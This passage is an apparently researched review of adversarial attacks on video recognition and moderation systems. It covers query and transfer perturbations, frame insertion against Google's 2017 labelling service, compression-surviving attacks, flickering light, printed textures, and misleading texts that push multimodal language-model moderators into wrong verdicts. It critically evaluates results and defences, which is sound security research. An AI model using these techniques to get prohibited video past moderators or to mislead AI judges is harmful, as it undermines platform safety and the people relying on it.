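In 2025, Ramesh Babu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, to choose which frames and regions to distort. One agent chooses frames, and another chooses a large patch in each frame and then a smaller patch within it, where the attack adds a distortion such as noise. Both agents earn a higher reward when the target model's confidence in the correct label drops, so the attacker needs to see that confidence score. Once the model gives a wrong label, the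 attack removes any unnecessary distortion.

They compared this attack with earlier ones on UCF101. Their targets included TSM, an image network that exchanges features between neighbouring frames. The earlier attacks included AstFocus, which also relies on reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Queries, TSM | Success, TSM | Queries, C3D | Success, C3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key frames and salient regions | 10,657 | 40% | 14,160 | 30% |
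| Geometric transformations | 3,782 | 88% | 7,045 | 75% |
| V-BAD | 2,803 | 84% | 4,890 | 75% |
| AstFocus | 1,138 | 96% | 4,224 | 90% |
| Ramesh Babu and colleagues, three distortions | 306–865 | 84–94% | 1,783–2,829 | 81–96% |

The new attack needed the fewest queries on both models, but AstFocus succeeded more often on TSM. Success rates can depend heavily on the test. The attack in the first row always succeeded in its original paper but succeeded in fewer than half of the cases here. A limit on queries or on the size of the change could explain the difference.

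The agents also need training before they can attack efficiently. Their reward comes from the target model, so training sends queries to it too. A developer testing their own model may not mind the extra queries, but an outsider has to count them along with those used in the attack.

### Why a shared encoder passes on its weaknesses

A transfer attack works to the extent that the same change to a video disrupts both the surrogate model and the target, which is more likely when the two have learned similar features. In the older form of the attack, the attacker trains a surrogate for the same task as the target, but a public encoder can make this training unnecessary.

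A system built on a public encoder f passes the encoder's output to a smaller network g, the head, which produces labels, so the whole system computes g(f(x)). If the developer has frozen the encoder, a perturbation δ that moves f(x + δ) far from f(x) gives the head an inaccurate representation of the video, whatever the head's task. The attack may still fail if the head ignores the features that changed.

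If developers train the encoder further, the attack weakens only gradually. Training turns each layer fᵢ into fᵢ + hᵢ, where hᵢ is what the layer has learned for the new task. Lu and colleagues show that these added terms cause the gap between the attacker's gradient and the target's. If the terms are small, the two gradients stay similar and the attack should transfer well. Heavy retraining makes the public encoder's gradient a less accurate approximation of the target's.

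### The Transferable Video Attack

In its simplest form, Lu and colleagues' attack only pushes apart the encoder's outputs for the original and the altered video. The full version, the Transferable Video Attack (TVA), adds two terms to this embedding loss, L₁. An embedding is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for a frame. The full objective is

L = L₁ + L_con + L_TC,

and the attack changes the pixels to raise it.

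The contrastive loss, L_con, treats the frames as a matching exercise. Let zᵢ be the embedding of original frame i and zᵢ′ the embedding of its altered version. In one direction, the loss for frame i is

−log [ exp(zᵢ · zᵢ′/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ′/τ) ].

The fraction is the share of frame i's total similarity to all the altered frames that comes from its own altered version. The loss rises as this share falls. The temperature τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. The formula matches cross-entropy, except that the "correct label" for each frame is its own altered version, so the attacker doesn't need to know the target's labels.

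TVA also computes the loss in the reverse direction, comparing each altered frame with all the originals, and averages the two losses. The gradient of the loss that starts from the originals only pushes an altered frame away from its own original, while the gradient of the reverse loss also pulls it towards the other originals.

The temporal consistency loss is

L_TC = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ [1 − cos(zₜ′, zₜ₊₁′)].

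Neighbouring frames normally have similar embeddings, so the cosine similarity for each pair is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. Raising the loss makes the embeddings change abruptly from one frame to the next.

### What TVA did to action detectors

An action detector names each action in an untrimmed video and finds where it starts and ends. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 8/255 on VideoMAE, a public video encoder, and tested them on four detectors using 100 random videos from the THUMOS14 dataset. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which rises with correct labels on the right stretch of video and falls with false detections.

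Three of the detectors used a frozen encoder, and the strongest version of the attack reduced their mAP from about 50% to below 1%. The fourth, AdaTAD, used a VideoMAE encoder that had been trained further for AdaTAD's own task, and its mAP fell from 53.17% to 3.05%. Across three random selections of videos, mAP fell on average from 53.45% to 3.62%, so the result does not depend on one particular selection.

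An ablation, which tests the method with some parts removed, shows which losses mattered for AdaTAD. MI-FGSM is a version of I-FGSM that carries some of each step's direction over to the next.

| Losses used | mAP with I-FGSM | mAP with MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.17% | 53.17% |
| Embedding | 21.08% | 19.18% |
| Embedding and temporal consistency | 20.15% | 17.91% |
| Embedding and contrastive | 12.43% | 4.84% |
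| All three | 10.68% | 4.07% |

The embedding loss alone accounts for most of the attack's effect, and the contrastive loss for most of the rest. The only term designed to disrupt the sequence of frames contributes about one or two points. The 3.05% figure comes from combining all three losses with another published attack, which reached 14.17% on its own.

TVA's advantage over simpler attacks was less consistent on open video-language models. Against VideoLLaVA, its ASR averaged 42.1% over 20 question-answering tasks, compared with 29.5% for I-FGSM, and ranged from 7.7% for navigation to 79.0% for fine-grained actions. Against LLaVA-NeXT, TVA reached 52.8% and ordinary MI-FGSM reached 51.5%, so access to the encoder mattered far more for that model than TVA's new losses.

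### The results on Gemini and GPT-5 mini

Lu and colleagues also tested the attack on two commercial models, using SigLIP, a public image encoder, as the surrogate. On the action recognition questions in SEEDBench, a set of tests for multimodal models, the attack had an ASR of 48.8% on Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% on GPT5-mini. These questions don't concern moderation, and both commercial models are now more than a year old.

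The test was small. Lu and colleagues drew 100 videos for each SEEDBench task, and the ASR covers only the questions that a model answers correctly before the attack. If they used the same sample here, each percentage is based on at most 100 answers and has a margin of error of at least about ten points either way. They do not report how many answers were correct before the attack or what effect random noise of the same size would have had. Some of a commercial language model's answers may change between two runs on the same video, and without a random-noise control these changes count as successes.

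For these two models, the budget was 16/255, twice the limit Lu and colleagues had set elsewhere to keep the change imperceptible. A common measure of visibility is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, which is higher when the picture is closer to the original. If every value changes by the full budget, the PSNR is about 30 dB at 8/255 and 24 dB at 16/255. In Hwang's viewer test, most participants noticed a change of 8 in a still frame but missed it in a video where it affected one frame in 32. TVA may alter every frame, so the video result does not apply to it.

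Even with the larger budget, the attack was less effective than on an open model. With the same surrogate and task and a budget of 8/255, TVA had an ASR of 76.1% on LLaVA-NeXT, which uses SigLIP as its encoder. The commercial results suggest that some weaknesses extend beyond models known to share an encoder, but there is too little evidence to say how often.

### FeatureFool and universal perturbations

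*FeatureFool* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also uses no queries, and no step-by-step optimisation. The attack finds the frame with the most motion in an unrelated video. A public 3D convolutional network then produces a map of the pixels in that frame that most strongly support its label. The attack adds a faint copy of this map to every frame of the video being disguised, so it works regardless of which frames the target samples.

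They tested it on C3D and I3D with 100 correctly classified videos from each of three action datasets. The ASR was 70% to 74% when the map came from a network with the same architecture and training dataset as the target, 64% to 68% when the architecture differed, and 64% to 70% when the training dataset differed. The targets were fairly weak. The I3D target classified 61.7% of UCF101 videos correctly, compared with 91.3% for the I3D model that Jiang and colleagues attacked.

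The strength of the pattern largely determines the result. At a quarter of the chosen strength, the attack success rate on the three datasets was 19% to 30%. At two and a half times the chosen strength, it was 95% to 97%, but the videos were badly degraded. At the chosen strength, the PSNR was 29 to 30 dB and the structural similarity was 0.87 to 0.89. With full access to the model, Mu and colleagues could still fool I3D at a much higher structural similarity of 0.96.

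In a test closer to moderation, Tang and colleagues then asked two open video-language models, VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video, whether 60 clips contained violent or criminal content or, for some clips, pornography. After the attack, VideoLLaMA2 missed the content in about 76% of cases and ShareGPT4Video in about 71%. Neither model was exposed to the map's source network, so this is a more demanding test of transfer than the one on C3D and I3D.

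These miss rates mean little without the rate for unaltered clips. Indirect evidence suggests that rate was low, since the models missed only 11% to 13% of clips altered by the weakest of four rival attacks. However, some of the figures for the rival attacks are hard to trust. Tang and colleagues report that the models missed 44% of the 20 pornographic clips under one attack, but that would be 8.8 clips, which isn't a whole number.

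FeatureFool's map is close to a universal perturbation, since the attacker can prepare it without seeing the video that will carry it. Kim and colleagues had already built universal perturbations for video from image models in 2023, so an attacker may not need a video model. The results on LLaVA-NeXT also support this, because SigLIP encodes single images. In V-BAD, however, the direction derived from image models was almost unrelated to the video model's gradient until queries had corrected it. Transfer from image models is most plausible where the target uses a similar image encoder.

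### From these experiments to a platform

A platform that reports only whether it has removed a video reveals much less than any of the query attacks assume. In the bowling example, the attacker learned from a 0.006 change in a probability. If the video stays up at 0.894, 0.900 and 0.906, all three queries return the same answer. Attacks that need only labels can search for the point where the decision changes, as Wei, Chen and colleagues did, but measuring the distance to that point takes several queries each time.

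Limits on use would also slow these attacks. At 50 uploads a day, V-BAD's average of 3,642 queries for I3D on UCF101 would take 73 days, and the 60,687 queries it needs to produce a chosen label would take more than three years. The smallest average in the 2025 comparison, 306 queries, would take about a week once the agents had finished training. Thousands of nearly identical uploads would also create a pattern the platform could detect. Transfer attacks avoid both problems, but the attacker has to upload the video to learn whether the perturbation works.

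Unknown preprocessing affects both kinds of attack, and Lu and colleagues measured some of its effect. When the system smoothed and resampled the video, dropped frames and shifted their timing, AdaTAD's mAP under TVA was 24.7%, nearly half its clean score. An attack that accounted for such transformations lowered it to 18.9%. The perturbation still did serious harm, but the detector had failed almost completely only when the altered frames reached it intact. Uploaders also do not control compression, which changes the video further.

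The labels add uncertainty too, because a moderation model may have only "allowed" and "prohibited", and pushing an embedding away from its original position does not necessarily push it towards "allowed". TVA needs no labels to compute its perturbation, but its results come from tasks where almost any change counts as success. FeatureFool's test on 60 clips is the closest of these experiments to a moderation decision, but the researchers chose the question, used open models, and tested video that no platform had processed first.

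## Tests on commercial and moderation-style systems

In spring 2017, researchers led by a group at the University of Washington changed the labels that a new Google service gave to videos, without needing gradients or adversarial perturbations. They exploited how the service picked frames, a stage that many laboratory attacks skip by treating the sampled frames as the input.

### Google's video labelling service in 2017

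Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API returned labels for a whole video and for each shot, and marked where the shots changed. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, tested it with three sample videos from Google's demonstration site and four pictures: a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop. In each test, they inserted one picture repeatedly into one video and left almost all the original frames in place. In all twelve combinations, the top label described the inserted picture, with 89% to 99% confidence. For example, a video originally labelled "animal", "wildlife" and "zoo" had the top label "Audi" after the car was inserted.

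Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms*, then worked out the cause. They submitted the same video several times and got identical results, down to the confidence scores, so the service was not sampling frames at random. They then made a one-minute video from a single picture of a building, and created variants in which a car replaced a different small set of regularly spaced frames. The service returned only car labels for one variant and only building labels for the others, which showed that it analyzed only one predictable set of frames. The pattern held for videos of different lengths, frame rates and compression formats.

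A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the frames it received did show a car. The usual adversarial examples did not work on the service. Hosseini and colleagues mention this only in a footnote and do not give the number of examples they tried or the size of the perturbations.

They also attacked shot-change detection, this time with a transfer attack. They wrote a simple detector that counts how many pixels of each brightness a frame contains and reports a cut where these counts change sharply. Its cuts mostly matched Google's. They then smoothed the frames around each cut until their detector missed it, and Google's service reported each of the three sample videos as a single shot. Slightly brightening one frame produced a false cut. Such errors matter for any system that labels shots separately, since a missed cut merges two scenes into one.

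The researchers tested labels for objects and scenes. The attack might also evade a moderation filter, but they did not test this. They argued that viewers would not take in an inserted picture, because people need about 50 milliseconds to comprehend an image and a single frame at 25 frames per second lasts 40 milliseconds. They did not check this with viewers, and one study they cite is titled *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*. Viewers may also notice a flash even if they cannot name the picture.

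The experiments date from March and April 2017. Google can change the sampling rule at any time, so the results are evidence only of how the service worked then.

### Random sampling as a remedy

Hosseini and colleagues proposed that the service read the same number of frames but choose them at random, so that an uploader could not target them. Suppose K of every r frames are insertions and the service draws L of those r frames. On average, KL/r of the drawn frames are insertions, so their expected share of the sample is K/r, the same as in the video, however many frames the service reads.

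The researchers could not change Google's code, so they left the regular sampling in place and inserted pictures at random positions, which has the same statistical effect as sampling frames at random. They used twice as many insertions as in the main attack. The labels mostly matched those of the original video, and none described the inserted picture.

How much random sampling helps depends on how the system aggregates frame scores. If insertions make up 4% of a video and the system samples 60 frames, it has a 91% chance of picking at least one inserted frame. One such frame hardly changes the mean score, but it can cause a false alarm if the system uses the maximum. Random sampling works much better against someone hiding a prohibited video behind harmless insertions, because about 96% of the sampled frames would still show the prohibited material.

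Randomness can also give the same video different labels on different runs, which makes errors harder to reproduce and appeals harder to settle.

### How many frames a system has to read

Random sampling protects against targeted insertions, but it does not make a short event easier to catch, because that depends on how closely the sampled frames are spaced. Suppose a system reads one frame every s seconds and an event lasts d seconds. If s is no larger than d, at least one sampled frame falls within the event. If s is larger, the chance of sampling an event that occurs at an arbitrary time is d/s. A system that reads a frame every five seconds therefore has a 20% chance of catching a one-second event. If the model needs k frames of the event to recognise the motion, s must be at most d/k.

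A system that chooses frames at random must read more of them to get the same guarantee. If it picks one random frame from each interval of s seconds, two neighbouring picks can be almost 2s seconds apart, so s must be no more than d/2 to catch every event lasting d seconds. The table gives the number of frames a system must read per hour of video, at 30 frames per second, to be certain of seeing at least one frame of every event.

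| Shortest event | Regular spacing | One random frame per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 360 | 720 |
| 2 seconds | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Half a second | 7,200 | 14,400 |
| One frame | 108,000 | 108,000 |

A system can avoid the doubling by keeping the spacing regular and randomising only the starting point, but that one random choice then fixes every sampled position. As a result, regularly spaced insertions will usually miss the sample completely but will sometimes fill all of it. Filling the whole sample is practically impossible when the system makes a separate random choice in each interval.

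YouTube reported in 2015 that users uploaded more than 400 hours of video every minute, according to Hosseini and colleagues. A system that samples frames at regular intervals would have to read 12,000 frames per second to catch every two-second event in that volume, and 48,000 to catch every half-second event. Reading every frame, at 30 frames per second of video, would take 720,000.

A model may process a frame and still give an answer that doesn't reflect what the frame shows. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) added clearly visible violence, crime or pornography to videos and asked five open video-language models whether the videos contained it. The models usually answered "no". The researchers attributed this to sparse frame sampling, loss of detail within frames, and a language model that gives too little weight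 to the encoder's output.

Cao and colleagues point out that many of these models read a fixed number of frames regardless of the video's length. Sixteen evenly spaced frames are about four seconds apart in a one-minute video and 225 seconds apart in a one-hour video. A test on short clips therefore overstates how much of a long upload the same model would sample.

### What compression does to a perturbation

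Video files reach a platform compressed, and platforms usually compress them again to offer several levels of quality. The compression software, called a codec, divides the video into groups of frames and stores the first frame of each group as a complete picture. For most other frames, it stores only how the picture has moved and a correction, called the residual, for the remaining differences.

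Video compression loses detail mainly through rounding. A conventional codec represents each block of a picture or residual as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, each with a number, called a coefficient, that gives its strength. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Fine patterns usually get larger steps because viewers are less likely to notice when they are lost.

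Here is what happens to a perturbation that adds 5 to a coefficient when the step size is 16.

| Original coefficient | Decoded without perturbation | With perturbation | Decoded with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 48 | 55 | 48 |
| 54 | 48 | 59 | 64 |

In the first two rows, rounding removes the perturbation. In the third, the perturbation pushes the coefficient across a rounding boundary, turning a change of 5 into a change of 16. The first row is the most common case for fine detail, because most fine patterns are weak or absent in a natural picture. Compression therefore removes much of a faint, noise-like perturbation, but not reliably, and an attacker who accounts for the rounding can look for changes that survive it.

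Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, in *RoVISQ*, which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2023, measured how well attacks survive compression. They passed attacked videos through DVC, a codec made of neural networks, before classification. Developers train such a codec to minimise

R + λD,

where R is the number of bits, D is the difference between the original and the decoded video, and λ sets how much quality counts. A low λ gives small files and heavy losses.

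The next table shows attack success rates against the SlowFast classifier on Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures. GeoTrap is an attack based on geometric transformations, and U3D is a universal perturbation. The RoVISQ perturbation was universal and computed on a different classifier, I3D.

| Compression setting | GeoTrap | U3D | RoVISQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 256 (heaviest compression) | 11.2% | 10.2% | 73.2% |
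| λ = 512 | 22.2% | 24.1% | 76.9% |
| λ = 1,024 | 38.9% | 37.0% | 78.7% |
| λ = 2,048 (lightest compression) | 54.6% | 60.2% | 81.5% |

SlowFast misclassifies about 10% of clean Jester videos. If Chang and colleagues counted these errors as successful attacks, the two older attacks had almost no effect at the heaviest compression. The sample was 108 videos, four per gesture, so each figure could be off by up to about nine percentage points, but the gap between RoVISQ and the older attacks is much larger.

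RoVISQ remains effective after compression because it computes gradients through both the classifier and the codec, so its search favours changes that still affect the classifier after decoding. It also exploits the codec's use of earlier frames to build later ones, which carries errors forward much as a recurrent classifier does. With full access to both models and a perturbation budget of 10/255, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of videos from UCF101 and Jester. The sparse attack by Wei and colleagues lost much of its effect in the same test, especially when it had to produce a chosen label.

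These results are a weaker guide to ordinary video files. Chang and colleagues tested misclassification only with the neural codec, which passes gradients back to the attacker. For the conventional codecs H.264 and H.265, they measured only picture quality and file size. One version of RoVISQ increased the number of bits under H.264 by 65%, compared with 46% for random noise, so the perturbation clearly affects conventional codecs, but whether it would still fool a classifier after conventional compression remains open. The comparison in the table also favours RoVISQ, because the attack was apparently developed with access to the codec used in the test, though not to the classifier.

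When Chang and colleagues applied JPEG compression to each frame before the neural codec, the attack's success rate on UCF101 fell from about 96% to between 71% and 81%, depending on the classifier. The JPEG step also reduced accuracy on clean videos by 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

### What viewers of RoVISQ saw

RoVISQ began as an attack on video streaming, and two of its versions deliberately degrade the picture viewers receive. Chang and colleagues asked 55 volunteers aged 20 to 40 to rate the noise in original and attacked videos from 1 (no perceptible noise) to 5 (bad enough that they would probably abandon the streaming service). The volunteers did not know which videos were which.

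For the original videos, 82.2% of the ratings were 1. For the attack on quality, 37.4% were 4 and 41.9% were 5. For the attack on both quality and file size, 61.1% were 5.

These ratings count as success for someone trying to ruin a rival's broadcast, but they would be a failure for an uploader who wants people to watch a prohibited video. The study therefore gives no evidence that viewers fail to notice a compression-resistant attack on a classifier.

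The survey did not include the bandwidth attack, the version used in the main classification tests. This attack aims to keep the decoded picture close to normal and increase the file size instead. On Jester, it changed picture quality by 0.1 dB but needed up to 2.4 times as many bits. A platform that knows roughly how well similar videos compress could treat such an increase as a warning sign, although fast movement and ordinary camera noise also make files larger.

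### Language models as judges of short videos

Some moderation systems use a multimodal language model to judge whether a video is acceptable. An attacker can try to mislead the model through any of its inputs, which include images, text and sometimes audio. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested still-image attacks meant to make models misidentify people or to get explicit images past a filter. They reported success rates of 22% to 100% across six production models. They computed the perturbations on public encoders, as TVA did for video.

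Mustakim, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead*, misled the models with text and left the videos unchanged. Their dataset, SVMA, contains 1,009 YouTube Shorts of about 10 to 90 seconds. Four annotators labelled each one appropriate or inappropriate, using a definition based on major platforms' rules that covers attacks on groups, harmful stereotypes and abusive language. About 55% were inappropriate. The annotators agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa was 0.911, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), but the researchers had removed videos about politics and war, where people are more likely to disagree.

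Each model received five frames from the video, a transcript and a description of the audio. It also received three misleading texts, which reinterpreted the pictures, the sound and the overall meaning. These texts presented inappropriate videos as innocent and harmless ones as disturbing. The model first wrote an explanation of the video, then chose a label from that explanation alone.

The table shows how often ten models gave the wrong answer.

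| Model | Harmless videos judged inappropriate | Inappropriate videos judged appropriate | All videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.1% | 97.1% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 94.5% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 91.9% | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 99.6% | 86.4% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 98.9% | 59.1% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
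| Gemma 3 12B | 91.2% | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| LLaVA 7B | 94.7% | 83.4% | 88.5% |
| LLaVA 13B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 93.5% |

Mustakim and colleagues do not report how often the models were wrong without the misleading texts, and their success rate includes videos that a model might have misjudged anyway. The texts must still have steered the models' answers, because ordinary errors alone cannot explain error rates of 77% to 95% when random guessing would be wrong about half the time. The overall figure for LLaVA 13B needs some caution because it is lower than the figures for both groups of videos, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two.

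The researchers' figures give little support to their conclusion that larger models generally resist the attack better. In three of the five pairs, the larger model's error rate was less than one percentage point lower, and in the LLaVA pair it was higher. Only in the Qwen pair was it much lower, at 77.0% compared with 92.4%, and the larger Qwen model still judged almost every harmless video inappropriate.

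GPT-4o mini was wrong on 80% to 84% of videos when only one of the three texts was misleading, compared with 91% when all three were. In early trials, texts that contradicted the frames often failed because models such as GPT-4o mini detected the mismatch. Texts that were consistent with the frames but changed their meaning worked better. This suggests that the models detect objects more reliably than they distinguish friendly laughter from mocking laughter.

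An uploader would have less influence than the researchers had. The three texts averaged more than 600 characters and went straight into the model's instructions. An uploader normally controls a title, a caption and any words in the video, and a moderation system can mark these as untrusted or withhold them from the model. The two-step procedure may also have made the models easier to mislead, because they could not check the explanation against the frames in the second step. The results therefore show a risk in mixing uploaders' text with a model's instructions, but they do not measure how often a misleading caption would defeat a moderation service. All ten models are also more than a year old.

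### Layers that the tests leave out

Each of these tests covers a single component or a short chain of components. None of them puts a video through a large platform's whole moderation process, which can combine a classifier with several other checks.

Hash matching compares a compact fingerprint of an upload with the fingerprints of known prohibited files. Perceptual hashes are designed to tolerate small changes, so a perturbation that fools a classifier may not prevent a match. Zhang and colleagues note that these fingerprints can also be attacked. Hash matching also cannot recognise a video that nobody has identified before.

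Audio can reveal content that the frames don't show. The Google service ignored audio in 2017, when Hosseini and colleagues changed the soundtrack and got the same labels. SVMA included audio only as text. A system that analyses speech and sound separately would give an attacker a second model to fool, and would also catch prohibited speech over harmless pictures.

Account signals, such as an uploader's history or a burst of nearly identical uploads, do not depend on the pixels. User reports do not either, and users see the video much as its maker intended. But they can report it only after watching it, so reports limit the spread of a prohibited video without preventing the first views.

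These layers can greatly reduce an attack's success rate. Suppose an attack makes a classifier miss 90 of 100 prohibited videos, and the other layers catch two-thirds of those. Thirty videos then stay up, so the attack's success rate is 90% against the classifier but 30% against the platform. The layers can also fail together if a platform uses the classifier's score to decide which videos its human reviewers see, because a perturbation that lowers the score also keeps the video out of their queue.

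## Tests on surveillance models and live cameras

An attacker can spend hours adjusting a video file before uploading it. An attacker targeting a live camera doesn't know in advance what it will record or which frame the classifier will treat as the start of a clip. Without access to the video stream, the attacker also has to change the scene itself, and lighting, distance and the lens all affect how that change appears in the pixel values.

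Researchers have tested attacks under these conditions in simulations, by changing the pixel values of recorded videos, and in staged tests, by putting a lamp or a printed pattern in front of their own camera. None of the five studies in this section reports an attack on an installed surveillance system, which would be the best evidence of the practical risk.

### One perturbation for a live stream

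Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, simulated an attack on the video classifier C3D, which can label a live stream by moving a window of 16 frames along it. They assumed the attacker knows the model and its training data and can alter the stream between the camera and the classifier, so the perturbation did not have to be captured by the camera.

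They used a universal perturbation, which the attacker can prepare in advance but which affects every action the camera records. If a shoplifter used one to avoid detection, the classifier might start labelling ordinary customers as shoplifters, and the false alarms could expose the attack. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a "dual-purpose" perturbation p, which hides one target action and leaves the labels of all other actions unchanged. They

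minimise λ · Σ −log[1 − Q(x + p)] + Σ −log Q(x + p) over p.

Q(x + p) is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label of clip x. The first sum covers clips of the target action, the second covers all other clips, and λ sets the weight of the target action. The second sum is ordinary cross-entropy, and the first reverses it, so the first sum falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label.

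A neural network called the generator produces the perturbation. It turns 100 random numbers into 16 frames of noise, with every value between −10 and 10. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a second network train against each other. Here the second network is the classifier under attack, and it stays fixed while the generator trains.

The attacker also does not know where each clip starts. Li and colleagues used an ordinary iterative attack to compute perturbations for the same frame at different positions in the clip. When the frame moved by one position, the correlation between the two perturbations was only 0.32 to 0.47, and for some larger moves it fell to 0.17. A perturbation computed for the wrong starting frame was therefore less likely to work.

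They solved this by repeating the 16 frames of noise in a loop. A window that starts at the fifth frame then contains frames 5 to 16 followed by frames 1 to 4. The noise frames rotate in this way during training, so the generator learns a perturbation that works from any starting point. A simpler version adds the same noise to every frame, which removes the alignment problem, but it worked only on some videos.

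The attack made the classifier mislabel the target action more than 80% of the time, both on UCF101, where one target was applying lipstick, and on the hand gestures in Jester. Li and colleagues report that the classifier still labelled other actions with relatively high accuracy. An intruder with this much control over a stream could also replace it with old footage, but with a perturbation, a person watching the screen still sees the real scene.

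### Flickering light

An attacker without access to the stream can try to change the lighting. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) shifted the colour of each frame uniformly, a change that a lamp can roughly reproduce. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, one each for red, green and blue in every frame, compared with about 13.5 million when altering every pixel value separately.

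The attack lowers the model's confidence in the correct label while two penalties limit how visible the flicker is. If δₜ is the offset in frame t and T is the number of frames, the penalties are

thickness = (1/3T) · Σ δₜ²

roughness = (1/3T) · Σ [(δₜ₊₁ − δₜ)² + (δₜ₊₁ − 2δₜ + δₜ₋₁)²].

Thickness measures how strong the offsets are. Roughness measures how much they change from one frame to the next and how abruptly that change shifts direction.

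In a video of someone juggling, minimising only thickness gave an average offset of 2.97% of the brightness range and an average change between frames of 4.84%. Minimising only roughness gave an offset of 7.45% and a change of 2.20%. Pony and colleagues judged the second version less noticeable, although its offsets were more than twice as large. They did not test this with viewers. Participants in Hwang's experiment easily noticed a flickering attack.

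The flicker has to be much stronger when the attacker doesn't know the video. The next table shows results for I3D on Kinetics-400 videos that the model originally labelled correctly.

| Attack | Fooling rate | Average offset, share of brightness range |
|---|---|---|
| Computed for one video | 100% | 1.0% |
| Universal | 93.0% | 15.5% |
| Universal, from any starting frame | 83.1% | 18.0% |

An average offset of 18% is about 46 levels on the scale of 0 to 255, nearly six times the usual perturbation budget of 8.

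At that strength, even random flicker causes many errors. Pony and colleagues compared the universal attack with flicker that jumped randomly between the attack's highest and lowest values.

| Largest offset allowed | Random flicker | Computed flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 93.0% |

At every limit, the computed pattern made I3D mislabel videos about twice as often as random flicker did. But at the highest limit, random flicker made the model mislabel almost half of the videos, so strong flicker would be a reliability problem even without an attacker.

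Pony and colleagues then staged the attack in a room with a colour-changing smart bulb, a camera and a person performing actions. I3D made two predictions per second from the latest 90 frames, or 3.6 seconds of video, so it responded late to the start and end of the attack.

In one version, Pony and colleagues computed a flicker pattern for an earlier recording of the scene. The pattern still worked when the person wore different clothes and the camera view had changed somewhat, and the model labelled ironing as drawing. Another version used a universal pattern and no knowledge of the scene. They acknowledge that people can see this pattern, and suggest that the attack matters mainly where nobody is watching or where an observer wouldn't suspect that the flicker is an attack.

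The researchers demonstrated the staged attack with example videos and did not report a success rate. The videos show that the attack can work in a small room where the attacker controls a lamp. The same lamp would change the picture much less in daylight or in a large hall.

### Printed textures

A printed pattern needs no power or network connection, but its appearance changes as the object or camera moves. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Across Viewpoints and Time*, tested whether one printed texture could fool a model across many videos and camera movements. The researchers had full access to the models they attacked, mainly V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and InternVideo2. These are large video models that learn general features before being trained for a specific task.

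The videos came from Something-Something V2, in which people handle everyday objects and the model classifies the action, and EPIC-KITCHENS-100, in which people film themselves cooking and the model predicts what they will do next. Neither dataset consists of surveillance footage.

Xia and colleagues marked a flat surface in each video and tracked it from frame to frame. They could then insert a digital texture as if it were attached to the object:

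x̃ₜ = (1 − Mₜ) · xₜ + Mₜ · Wₜ(δ).

Here xₜ is the original frame, δ is the texture and Wₜ places it at the right angle and size for frame t. The mask Mₜ is 1 where the texture is visible and 0 elsewhere, for example where a hand covers it. In the cooking videos, the visible texture filled about 2% of the frame on average.

A change that helps the attack on one video can weaken it on another. TARA therefore works in two stages. It first makes the model's internal features for different attacked videos more alike and moves them away from the features of the clean videos. It then adjusts the texture to lower the probability of each correct label, giving more weight to videos that show less of the texture.

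The table gives attack success rates on videos that Xia and colleagues had not used to compute the texture. EOT (expectation over transformation) is an older method that optimises a pattern's average effect over many views. AVT is an earlier model for predicting actions.

| Model and task | Black texture | Random texture | EOT | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, next action | 3.3% | 4.7% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
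| V-JEPA 2.1, next action | 5.0% | 5.5% | 57.1% | 67.1% |
| AVT, next action | 5.0% | 6.1% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| V-JEPA 2, current action | 5.6% | 4.9% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE, current action | 10.8% | 1.8% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2, current action | 2.9% | 0.3% | 13.2% | 25.7% |

The black and random textures are controls that measure how many errors come from simply covering part of the scene. They usually caused few errors, but with VideoMAE the black texture caused errors in 10.8% of cases, and TARA's texture added only about seven percentage points. TARA's lead over EOT is also uncertain for some models. The AVT test, for example, had 60 videos, so a gap of five points is three videos.

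The texture's success came mostly from allowing for movement. When Xia and colleagues computed the texture at a fixed position in the centre of the picture, its average success rate across the three next-action models was 6.6%, close to the 4.4% for a black texture. The full method reached 41.1%. On V-JEPA 2, the full method succeeded in 43.2% of cases with new videos and familiar movements, but only 28.8% when both videos and movements were new.

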